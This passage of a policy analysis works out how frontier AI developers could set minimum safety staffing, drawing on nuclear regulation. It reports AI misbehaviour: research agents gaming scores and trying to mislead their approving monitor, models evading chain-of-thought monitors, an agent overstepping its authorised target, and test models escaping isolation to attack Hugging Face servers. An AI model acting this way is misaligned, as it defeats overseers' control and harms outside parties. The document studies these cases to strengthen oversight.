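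An adequacy standard gives a company no figure to manipulate, but the company can defend almost any staffing level as adequate, and the regulator has to prove otherwise with less information than the company has. A fixed number encourages companies to relabel other employees as safety staff if the law counts job titles instead of tested competence.

Company size complicates the choice, because a small company can build a dangerous model. SB 53 spares developers below the revenue threshold from publishing a framework, and the Code of Practice lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports on their models. Those allowances make sense for paperwork but less sense for a night watch, which needs 11 people to fill two seats whether the company employs 100 people or 10,000. A single figure for the whole safety workforce would be even worse, because a number that a small developer could afford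 would be almost negligible at a large one.

The best arrangement is probably a general duty to have adequate resources, which each developer meets by declaring a baseline that a regulator can reject. Fixed numbers would be useful for a few duties that hardly vary between companies, such as having at least one person awake at all times who can cut off a model's access to the internet. A small developer that could not afford overnight staff could declare that it had none and keep its agent offline outside working hours.

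## Working out roles and headcount from safety claims

A developer that declares its own staffing needs a way to get from its published promises to a list of roles with a number beside each. British nuclear operators start from their activities: the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum tells them to establish clearly what work the organisation does, and then to identify the roles and numbers that the work requires. AI developers have no settled list of activities, but they do publish safety claims, so an equivalent method for AI has to begin one step earlier. Adapted from the nuclear guidance, it would run as follows:

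1. Collect the safety claims in the developer's safety framework, risk reports and safety cases.
2. For each claim, list the activities that keep it true.
3. Keep the activities that could lead to harm if someone did them badly or not at all.
4. Name the role that performs each activity and the role that checks it.
5. State the competence each role requires.
6. Estimate the yearly work and convert it into people.
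7. Assign the roles to posts, so that each one belongs to somebody on the organisation chart.

Some developers have already done part of the first step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight numbered claims about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Claim 5 is that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour would probably be caught or contained before they caused a catastrophe. The report's safeguards include monitoring of the company's own model use, isolated test environments and code reviews, all of which need continuing work. Claim 3.1 needs less work because it relies on experience with earlier models, which would not be lost if staff left, but someone would still have to judge whether each new model was similar enough for that experience to apply.

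### Which activities count

ONR includes an activity in the nuclear baseline if it could harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, when "inadequately conceived or executed". The word "conceived" means the baseline covers the people who design a test or decide what to record, as well as those who carry out the work. For an AI developer, the equivalent criterion is whether designing or executing the activity badly could make a safety claim false, or leave nobody able to tell that it was false.

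The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also applies the test to inaction, and to people who supervise, govern, challenge or directly support the work. Including inaction suits AI, where a typical failure might be that nobody repeats an evaluation after a model gains access to a new tool. Some operators group the people identified by how they could cause harm: a control room operator directly and at once, a designer directly but later, and others only indirectly. At an AI developer, the corresponding people might be the on-call engineer who can cut off a misbehaving agent, the scientist who designs the test for biological weapons capabilities, and the data engineer, the easiest of the three to overlook, who maintains the logs that investigators would need months later.

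A recruiter who is slow to fill evaluation posts also affects safety, but so indirectly that the role can be left off the list, as canteen staff can be at a nuclear site. ONR wants operators to stop breaking the organisation down once further detail adds nothing. For example, splitting a classifier engineer's role into labelling data and retraining the classifier is useful only if the two tasks need different people.

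### Tracing one claim to named roles

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against this, so the safety claim is roughly that the protections are no weaker than when they began. They include classifiers (AI filters that screen conversations for dangerous content), which must be at least as robust as the company's first version, and controls on who can be exempt from them. The other protections are red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards), bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find a way past them), threat intelligence and security controls.

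In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided these protections into seven activities, listed in the first column below. Anthropic does not set out the roles in this form, so the other two columns are a reconstruction of what a safety baseline might list.

| Activity | Role that performs it | Role that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Classifier engineer | Tester who compares each version with the original |
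| Offline monitoring of conversations | Misuse analyst | Senior analyst who rereads a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Access controls | Reviewer of exemption requests | Auditor who confirms that exemptions work as approved |
| Bug bounty | Bounty manager | Biologist who judges how dangerous the answers are |
| Threat intelligence | Threat researcher | Outside specialist who challenges the findings |
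| Rapid response | Response lead | Tester who confirms that the fix works |
| Security of model weights, the files that contain the trained model | Security engineer | Tester who tries to break in |

The promise in the first row is a comparison with the first classifiers, so somebody has to keep those classifiers, or a record of how they performed against a fixed set of attacks. A list of protections alone would omit this duty, and the company could then have excellent filters but be unable to show that they were as robust as promised.

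The activities also depend on each other. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) intended to update its classifiers regularly with what it learned from monitoring, incidents, bounties and red-teaming. If a developer working this way closed its bounty programme, its classifiers would work just as well the next day. But its engineers would hear about fewer new attacks, and the classifiers would gradually miss more of them. The inclusion test is meant to catch this kind of delayed harm.

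The roles in the table need different expertise. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, reviewers would judge whether a partner asking for looser safeguards was trustworthy and had a beneficial use in mind, which requires skill in investigating organisations more than in training classifiers. For evaluation teams, a developer could adapt the standard in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical company, drawing mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Under that standard, each team would include members with relevant research or engineering experience, experience designing established evaluations, or at least three years of applied work in the field.

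That standard applies to a team, so one well-qualified member might be enough to meet it. A baseline should attach the requirement to a role, so that managers can see what they would lose if that member left. For example, the biologist who judges bounty entries needs to know which answers would really help someone make a weapon, but the manager who pays the rewards does not.

People who approve the work also pass the inclusion test, even if they never run an experiment. At Anthropic, subject experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy sets no staffing level for judging what is sufficient. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee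 oversees the decisions. A baseline would include all of these roles, and the company would have to make sure that nobody checked their own work.

### From work to people

Once a developer knows what the work is, it can estimate how many people the work needs:

**people needed = yearly workload ÷ (working weeks × utilisation factor × share of the post spent on the role)**

The workload is in person-weeks. ONR expects a company to set a single utilisation factor for the whole business. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum says the things that reduce this factor include absences and time spent on line management.

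A hypothetical developer releases six models a year and tests each one in the four risk domains that METR's template always includes: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. If each domain takes 12 person-weeks per release, the workload is 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 person-weeks a year. With a utilisation factor of 0.7, each evaluator is available for 36.4 of the year's 52 weeks. Dividing 288 by 36.4 gives 7.9, so the company needs eight evaluators who work only on these tests.

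The factor already allows for leave, so the number of weeks has to stay at 52. A company that first subtracted six weeks of holiday would count the holiday twice and arrive at nine people. The last term in the formula has a much larger effect. If the evaluators spent half their time helping product teams, the same safety work would need 16 people.

If the company doubles its releases to 12 a year, the workload rises to 576 person-weeks and the required number of evaluators rises to 16. The company still has eight evaluators, but that is now half the number it needs, which counts as a cut in a safety baseline. Each test gets six person-weeks instead of 12.

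The company could hire eight more people or reduce the work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. If the invented company limited itself to six releases a year, its required level would return to eight without any hiring. The work would fall by less if the company kept using new models internally, because those need testing too. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

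A developer that counted only releases would underestimate its testing workload. Under METR's template, the developer also runs lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles during development, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Software could run some of the lighter tests, which would reduce the work for staff.

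The number of domains also varies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies, and lists two domains in Meta's framework and five in Google DeepMind's. By the same arithmetic, two domains would need four evaluators and five would need ten. These figures are not estimates for Meta or Google DeepMind, because companies group risks differently. A weakness of this method is that a developer with too few staff could meet the requirement by removing a domain from its framework, and so claiming less, instead of hiring.

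A yearly total also doesn't show how much work falls just before each release. In the invented example, one release needs 48 person-weeks of testing. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators the finished model at least 20 working days before launch. To finish in 20 days, 12 evaluators would have to work on it at once, with nobody on holiday. Eight would need six weeks, so they would have to start on an unfinished version of the model, or managers would have to allow two more weeks. The baseline should record which option the company is relying on.

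### A sample entry

The total of eight assumes that evaluators can replace each other, which is doubtful when one specialises in microbiology and another in computer security. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum suggests grouping interchangeable posts, but warns operators not to lose sight of specific capabilities when they do. Separate entries for each domain would be safer. This one, for the same invented developer, covers biological risk, and for simplicity it treats biology as the whole of the weapons domain:

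| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | "Before every release, we find out whether the model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon." |
| Role | Biological risk evaluator: designs, runs and interprets the tests |
| Checked by | An evaluator from another domain, who repeats a sample of the tests |
| Competence | Laboratory experience in microbiology; has worked on at least two earlier model evaluations |
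| Required level | 2 (6 releases × 12 person-weeks ÷ 36.4 = 1.98) |
| Actual level | 1 (a second evaluator has joined but is still in training) |
| Deputy | None until the training ends in March; a contract biologist reviews the results until then |
| Compute | Enough reserved compute to finish the tests within six weeks |
| Authority | Can declare a test incomplete, which holds the release until a named executive decides in writing |

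The company has two people in biological evaluation, so a simple headcount would show no shortfall. The entry shows a shortfall because it counts only people who can already do the job. If the other three domains were fully staffed, a company-wide total of seven out of eight would make the gap look small, even though the company would be missing half of its capacity to test for biological risk.

The claim belongs in the entry because a manager who wanted to move the remaining evaluator to another project could then see which promise the company would no longer be able to keep. The compute and authority fields have no direct counterpart in the forum's sample table, which lists numbers, vulnerabilities and mitigation. An AI developer needs them because two competent evaluators could not support the claim if they had no compute to run the tests on, or if managers could release the model before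 the tests were finished.

### Safety work inside product teams

People outside any safety team may do much of the work that keeps a safety claim true. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example, a failure at Anthropic. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters that block dangerous biological content in those chats. It had also turned off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer.

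Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people sent during the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

Hiring more misuse analysts would not have solved the problem, because the alerts never reached them. The missing duty was making sure that the filters and logs worked everywhere they were supposed to. At many companies, that duty might belong to whoever maintains the internal tools. It clearly passes the inclusion test, but a baseline drawn up beforehand could easily have left it out, since few people would look for safety work in a software setting. A developer is more likely to find such duties if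 it also works backwards from each protection and lists who or what could switch it off.

Dispersed work is hard to count as well. Suppose four product teams each have an engineer who spends a tenth of their time keeping the safety logs working. Together they provide about 15 person-weeks a year, less than half of what one full-time employee could supply. If the company recorded this as 0.4 of a person, it might conclude that one engineer could cover the work and let the other three go. But each engineer knows only one product, so the baseline should list four people at 10% each. Otherwise, cuts to product teams could remove half of the role without eliminating any safety posts.

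A list of every engineer whose code might affect a safeguard would be too long. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that having many roles makes a baseline, and every change to it, more complicated to manage. A developer could instead list the few people who can change a safeguard, and one role that regularly sends test messages through every product to confirm that the filters and logs respond. These tests would probably have exposed the Anthropic setting sooner, if they had included the contractors' route into the model.

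### How far to trust the numbers

The estimate of 7.9 people is uncertain because the 12 person-weeks could be anything from nine to 16, and the utilisation factor could be between 0.65 and 0.75. Across those ranges, the team would need between six and 12 people. Eight is a reasonable figure to declare, but the company should record the range and the assumptions next to it. If the team later shrank from eight evaluators to seven, the company could not conclude from this calculation alone that it was too small, but a team of four would be too small under every assumption in the range.

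Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does not expect a detailed task analysis for every activity, but it may want one for particular actions that the safety case depends on. An AI developer could make the same distinction. If it claims that staff can cut off a runaway agent within five minutes, it should time them doing it. For threat research, a rough estimate of the staff needed is enough.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum says that a nuclear operator without a record to rely on can use data from similar sites, and work from first principles where those data are not enough. A frontier developer could start by logging the hours its evaluators spend on the next few releases.

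Hours spent on past work can be too low a basis for an estimate if that work was rushed. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A developer that based its estimate on a rushed round of testing would allow too little time for later rounds. It should estimate the time needed for all the tests it intended to run, including the parts it had to skip.

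Even a good headcount estimate may soon be out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons against its biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. A developer with such a tool may need far fewer hours of human red-teaming. But an engineer still has to fix each vulnerability the system finds, and a tester has to confirm the fix, so the minimum staffing for those roles could rise.

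## Alignment and evaluation staff

Evaluation staff test what a model can do and how it behaves, before and after release. Alignment staff try to make the model pursue the goals its developer intended. In a safety baseline, evaluators would support claims like "We would know if this model could help a novice make a biological weapon," and alignment staff would support claims like "This agent will not attack computers it has no permission to touch." The work overlaps because people who change a model's behaviour also test whether the change worked, so a developer has to record which team holds each role or it may count the same person twice.

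### Evaluation roles

A single release can involve a lot of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, has separate sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Other sections cover safeguards, threat modelling and the company's internal use of the model. The people who produce such a document fill at least four roles.

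Domain specialists, such as microbiologists and security researchers, decide what a test should cover and judge what a good answer would enable someone to do. Without them, a company might test whether a model can recite textbook facts but not whether it can rescue a failed experiment. Specialists don't have to mark every answer. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), experts write grading guidance for tests of scientific help, and software scores the answers. This saves time, but a mistake in the guidance affects every score.

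Some specialists can come from outside the company. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent biological assessment of OpenAI's model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in its screening-evasion test. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness was limited to one layer of protection.

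Under ONR's approach to contractors, SecureBio would probably be outside the baseline, because it came in for a particular project. But the baseline would include the employees OpenAI still needed to understand the finding and correct the model before the launch.

Elicitation specialists try to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or instructions. METR compared 12 safety frameworks in December 2025 and found this aim in seven, while nine covered when or how often to run evaluations. Only Magic and Naver covered timing but not elicitation. A baseline built only from the promises in their frameworks might leave the role out, even though any claim that a model *cannot* do something depends on it. Losing an elicitation specialist is also hard to notice, because the tests still finish on time and the model's lower scores make it look safer.

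Test engineers build the software that runs the evaluations and record which version of the model each result describes. Without this record, results can be misread. For example, SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone who confused them could have taken the fully protected version's refusals as evidence about the model alone.

Reviewers check whether the results support the claim, which takes more than seeing that a test was passed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an August 2026 experiment in which AI agents retrained small models to behave better. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. The best method for each of ten problems passed this check, yet all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five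 of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The samples were so small that the check would catch only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but a manager who saw only "passed" would not know it.

One person can hold more than one of these roles, as long as nobody is the only reviewer of their own test. Engineers and elicitation specialists can often work across several risk domains. Biologists usually can't evaluate cyberattacks, so a developer is likely to run short of domain specialists first.

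### Alignment work that supports a release

Some alignment work is as closely tied to a release as testing is. Staff train the model to behave as intended, investigate unexpected behaviour, and carry out behavioural audits, in which they put the model in situations that might lead it to deceive, sabotage or exceed its permissions. Software can generate many of the situations and grade the responses, but people decide which behaviours to look for and how to act on the results.

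One OpenAI evaluation shows how these tasks fit together. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, staff at OpenAI had to work out what had gone wrong and turn it into a repeatable test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when tested without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A score of zero is good evidence about similar situations but weaker evidence about an agent that oversteps in some new way, so this work has to continue after a model passes.

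A developer can estimate the staff it needs for training and audits from the hours they take, as it would for evaluations. Staffing for anomalies is harder because they are unpredictable. If the same four people train the next model and investigate strange behaviour in the current one, a serious anomaly will either delay the training or go unexplained. The baseline should specify which of these the developer accepts. A developer that accepts neither has to keep some staff time free, and it can roughly estimate how much from its log of past anomalies.

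### Whether open-ended research belongs in a minimum

Much alignment research doesn't support any particular release. Researchers may study why models deceive, or how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. This work might matter more than everything else in the baseline, but nobody knows how much of it is enough.

The obvious objection to including research on supervising future models is that a baseline lists what a developer needs to keep its current safety claims true. Closing such a project would not immediately make today's model more dangerous. There is also no clear limit on how many researchers the work could use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. That would probably still be true if the number of researchers doubled, so it doesn't help a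 company decide whether it needs 20 or 200. Managers would have to pick the required number, and an auditor would have no good way to challenge it. A fixed quota might also stop a company from moving researchers to an urgent problem with a model already in use.

The methods behind a safety claim can stop working as models change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. Although it also found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. If nobody is working on those techniques, a claim that depends on monitoring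 may hold for this model but not for a later one. ONR already includes work whose faults are discovered only later.

Some companies also rely on research in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found that, for the risk of losing control of a model, companies typically describe open research directions instead of developed safeguards. A company that relies on research to address a risk cannot easily argue that the research is optional. The paper also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Evaluators mostly test for dangers already described, and open-ended research is one of the few ways to find others.

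The case for including alignment research in the baseline has a gap, because a developer could choose not to build a more capable model. It would then need staff to maintain its existing safety claims, but not to solve the problems of a stronger system. A phased baseline can account for this by making the research a requirement for the next stage. Before starting to train a much more capable model, the developer would check whether it has methods that will work on that model. Frontier developers plan to keep building more capable models, so they would need some research capacity now.

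The baseline could treat that capacity in at least three ways. It could list it as a capability, meaning named skills that the company must not lose, list it as a funded programme with a set number of people or a budget, or leave it out. Suppose a developer has 30 researchers doing open-ended alignment work, three of whom know how to monitor a model without relying on its written reasoning. The table shows whether each form of baseline would reveal a shortfall after three different changes.

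| Change | Capability to be kept | Funded programme of 30 | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers move to product work, but the three monitoring experts stay | No | Yes | No |
| The three monitoring experts leave, and the company hires three people in another field | Yes | No | No |
| 20 researchers move to product work, and the company relabels 20 product researchers as alignment staff | No | No | No |

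Leaving the research out of the baseline is the simplest option, but it would let a company close the whole programme without a review. An entry for a funded programme would reveal large cuts but not the loss of a skill that only a few people have. A capability entry would reveal the loss of such a skill but could miss large cuts. It is the easiest of the three options to justify, because each skill can be linked to a safety claim or to the company's plans for its next model. Neither entry would reveal other work relabelled as safety research unless somebody checks what the researchers work on.

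It is probably best to require the capability and record the size of the programme as a target. The company would need at least two people with each skill, and they would need enough time to keep doing research, because someone who last ran an experiment two years ago may no longer be able to replace a failing monitor. Dropping from 30 researchers to ten would not breach this baseline if each skill was still covered, but the company would have to record and explain the change. This is a low minimum that would preserve the ability to work on alignment but would not ensure that the problem is solved in time.

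### Published safety headcounts

The public has little reliable information about how many people do this work. Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

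Safety staffing varies widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both numbers are part of the same total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. But the column's counting method is undisclosed, according to Mentat, and the total comes with no definition of a safety role. A count could include any of alignment research, red-teaming, policy work and the handling of abusive users.

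The definition can change the result several times over. Imagine a developer with 1,000 employees:

- 20 do open-ended alignment research
- 12 do alignment work for releases
- 8 evaluate models
- 30 investigate misuse
- 15 protect the model's files

Counting only the researchers gives 2%. Adding release work and evaluation gives 4%, and adding everyone else on the list gives 8.5%. None of these figures includes a product engineer who spends one day a fortnight keeping the safety logs working. Two companies with identical staff could therefore honestly publish very different numbers.

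Job advertisements are another source. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed open roles at leading developers and found that the share in sales and related work rose in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Vacancies give some indication of where a company is growing, but they are a poor guide to existing staff, since a safety team with no open roles might be fully staffed or might have lost its budget.

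Company filings may eventually be more useful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, is the year's most prominent filing from a frontier developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from a close reading, none of them about the size of the company's safety teams. One is that the filing mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical issue and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

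Even an exact, audited headcount would not show how many safety staff a developer needs. A regulator could make headcounts comparable across developers by asking each one to report full-time equivalents for the same list of roles, counting people who split their time only for the part they spend on safety.

### Whether AI agents can count as staff

AI agents already do some of the work described above at low cost. Earlier in 2026, agents built by Wen and colleagues outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic measured success as the share of the performance gap that the agents recovered, where 1.0 would match a model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours of research and cost about $18,000.

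The August experiment by Chen and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of problems. Teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They worked on small models, with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

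For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour against the $150 the researchers received.

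Agents may also be able to help train a frontier model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the early version's score on a behavioural audit reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Writing this data is close to the operational work that a baseline would list, so the number of staff needed to train models for intended behaviour could fall quickly.

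All of these tasks came with a score. Humans had chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or has no benchmark. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that developers can give agents tasks with an easily verified score, but that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and why.

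The evidence is weaker on that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs where experienced researchers had been confident of their preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

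With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which models have better judgement. The human figure is also an approximation that combines scores different people gave to each proposal. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%. Even so, a company would not appoint a person to review research proposals based on results like these.

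AI did much better on a different benchmark. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, reaching the same score with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The eight tasks came from general AI research and development, not safety in particular. The two results are compatible, because a model may be excellent at investigating a question it is given and still be poor at judging which safety question is worth the effort.

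Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases were harmless in themselves: an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, however, an agent tried to mislead the system that approved its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code as monitor and confirmed the cheating as reviewer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

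The most sensible rule for a safety baseline is that agents can reduce the required staffing level but never count towards the actual level. If agents take over half the hours of testing, the baseline should require fewer hours from people. Counting each agent as a member of staff would make the staffing numbers meaningless, because a company could start another thousand copies in an afternoon. The copies would also tend to miss the same things, so they could not check each other as two people with different training might.

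Agents may reduce staffing by less than they reduce hours of work. The hypothetical developer that needed eight evaluators could give 60% of their work to agents. If checking the agents took a fifth of the time saved, the remaining work would need only five people. But the company tests four risk domains, and five people could provide a specialist and a deputy for each only if three of them were competent in two domains. The range of expertise needed would then limit further cuts more than the hours of work would.

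In its baseline, a developer should mark the work that AI agents do, as nuclear operators mark roles held by contractors. If an agent misbehaves and the developer has to shut down that model everywhere, the developer loses part of its safety workforce just when it needs people to investigate. For each entry, it should list who would take over the work, or which activities would stop until someone could.

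People must retain some knowledge however capable AI agents become. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety, even as they automate those processes. Keeping records of those details is not enough. The paper also advises against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting it. Agents could take on more of this work as the evidence for trusting them improves, but the benchmark results so far don't provide such a justification.

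The recommendation applies by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A company at that point would be tempted to make those layoffs, and might lose the last people who understood how its safeguards worked.

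The closest nuclear equivalent to these staff is the design authority, the people who understand how the plant is meant to work. A frontier developer's baseline could list at least two people who understand how the company trained each model, two who understand its safeguards and two who understand its evaluations. The company could test their understanding by asking them to explain, without help from an AI model, why the evidence supports a release and what result would have changed their minds.

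## Security, monitoring and incident-response staff

A safety baseline has to state which hours each security, monitoring and incident-response role covers, as well as how many people it needs. An alignment researcher who is ill can run an experiment a day later, but if nobody watches a company's AI agents overnight, reading the logs the next day may be too late to stop an agent that has attacked somebody.

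Security staff protect model weights and internal systems from outsiders, dishonest employees and the company's own models. Monitoring staff watch for harmful behaviour by AI agents, whether customers use them or they work inside the company. Incident responders take over when something goes wrong. AI rules don't list these roles, so the table reconstructs what a baseline might contain.

| Function | Role | Competence | Hours to cover |
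|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Engineer who controls access to weights and isolates test environments | Cloud, network and identity systems | Working hours, otherwise on call |
| Security | Analyst who reads intrusion alerts | Recognising attacks, including attacks by the company's own models | All hours |
| Security | Tester who tries to break in | Attacking similar systems | Working hours, before each new environment opens |
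| Monitoring | Reviewer of flagged agent behaviour | Knowing how agents normally work and how they cheat | Whenever agents are running |
| Monitoring | Engineer who maintains the detection software | Machine learning and logging | Working hours, otherwise on call |
| Response | Incident lead | Coordinating teams under pressure | On call at all hours |
| Response | Investigator | Digital forensics and reading agents' logs | Working hours, longer during an incident |
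| Response | Notification officer | Reporting rules and contacts at agencies | On call at all hours |

A developer can reduce some of these hours. If its agents ran for only 12 hours each weekday, it would need a reviewer for 60 hours a week, which two people could cover. It can't reduce security hours this way, because a thief can copy stored weights even when no agents are running.

Software does most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, so a flag means only that the agent's actions need review.

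The number of alerts may be modest. When OpenAI monitored its own coding agents, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that people had to review, many of them from deliberate tests, according to *openai coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. If each review took half an hour, they would take 500 hours, or about 16 weeks of one person's available time. The workload has probably grown since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models and every internal use that involves tools. Even a small number of alerts takes several people to cover if some arrive overnight.

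### Six people for one seat

At the 32 hours a week per person assumed earlier, filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.25 people, or six in practice. Six people supply 192 hours, which leaves 24 spare. Half an hour of overlap at each of three daily shift changes would use 10.5 of those spare hours.

If one of the six leaves, the other five supply 160 hours a week, which leaves the seat eight hours short even without handovers. Covering the gap takes only 1.6 hours of overtime each on average, but some weeks will require more because the utilisation factor is an average and absences tend to cluster around holidays and flu outbreaks. The next table shows how many hours each remaining person has to work to keep the seat filled, excluding handovers.

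| People away that week | Team of six | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 33.6 |
| One | 33.6 | 42 |
| Two | 42 | 56 |
| Three | 56 | 84 |

In an average week, someone on a team of five is away, so slight overtime becomes normal. When two people are away, the other three work 56 hours each. A team of six reaches that point only when three are away. The seat is filled either way, so an auditor would have to check timesheets to see the difference. Tired reviewers are more likely to dismiss an alert they should have investigated.

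A minimum number of staff on duty makes sense for these roles. If a developer claims that someone will review a dangerous agent's behaviour within minutes, the claim is false whenever nobody is on duty. No such minimum can be set for alignment researchers on a given afternoon, because nothing in particular goes wrong if none are working. The baseline should record both the one person who must be on duty and the six people needed to keep that post filled at all times.

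### The Hugging Face attack

An incident team must be able to detect harmful behaviour, restrict or shut down the system responsible, preserve evidence, notify the authorities and anyone affected, and investigate. OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026, after models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

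The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
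| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
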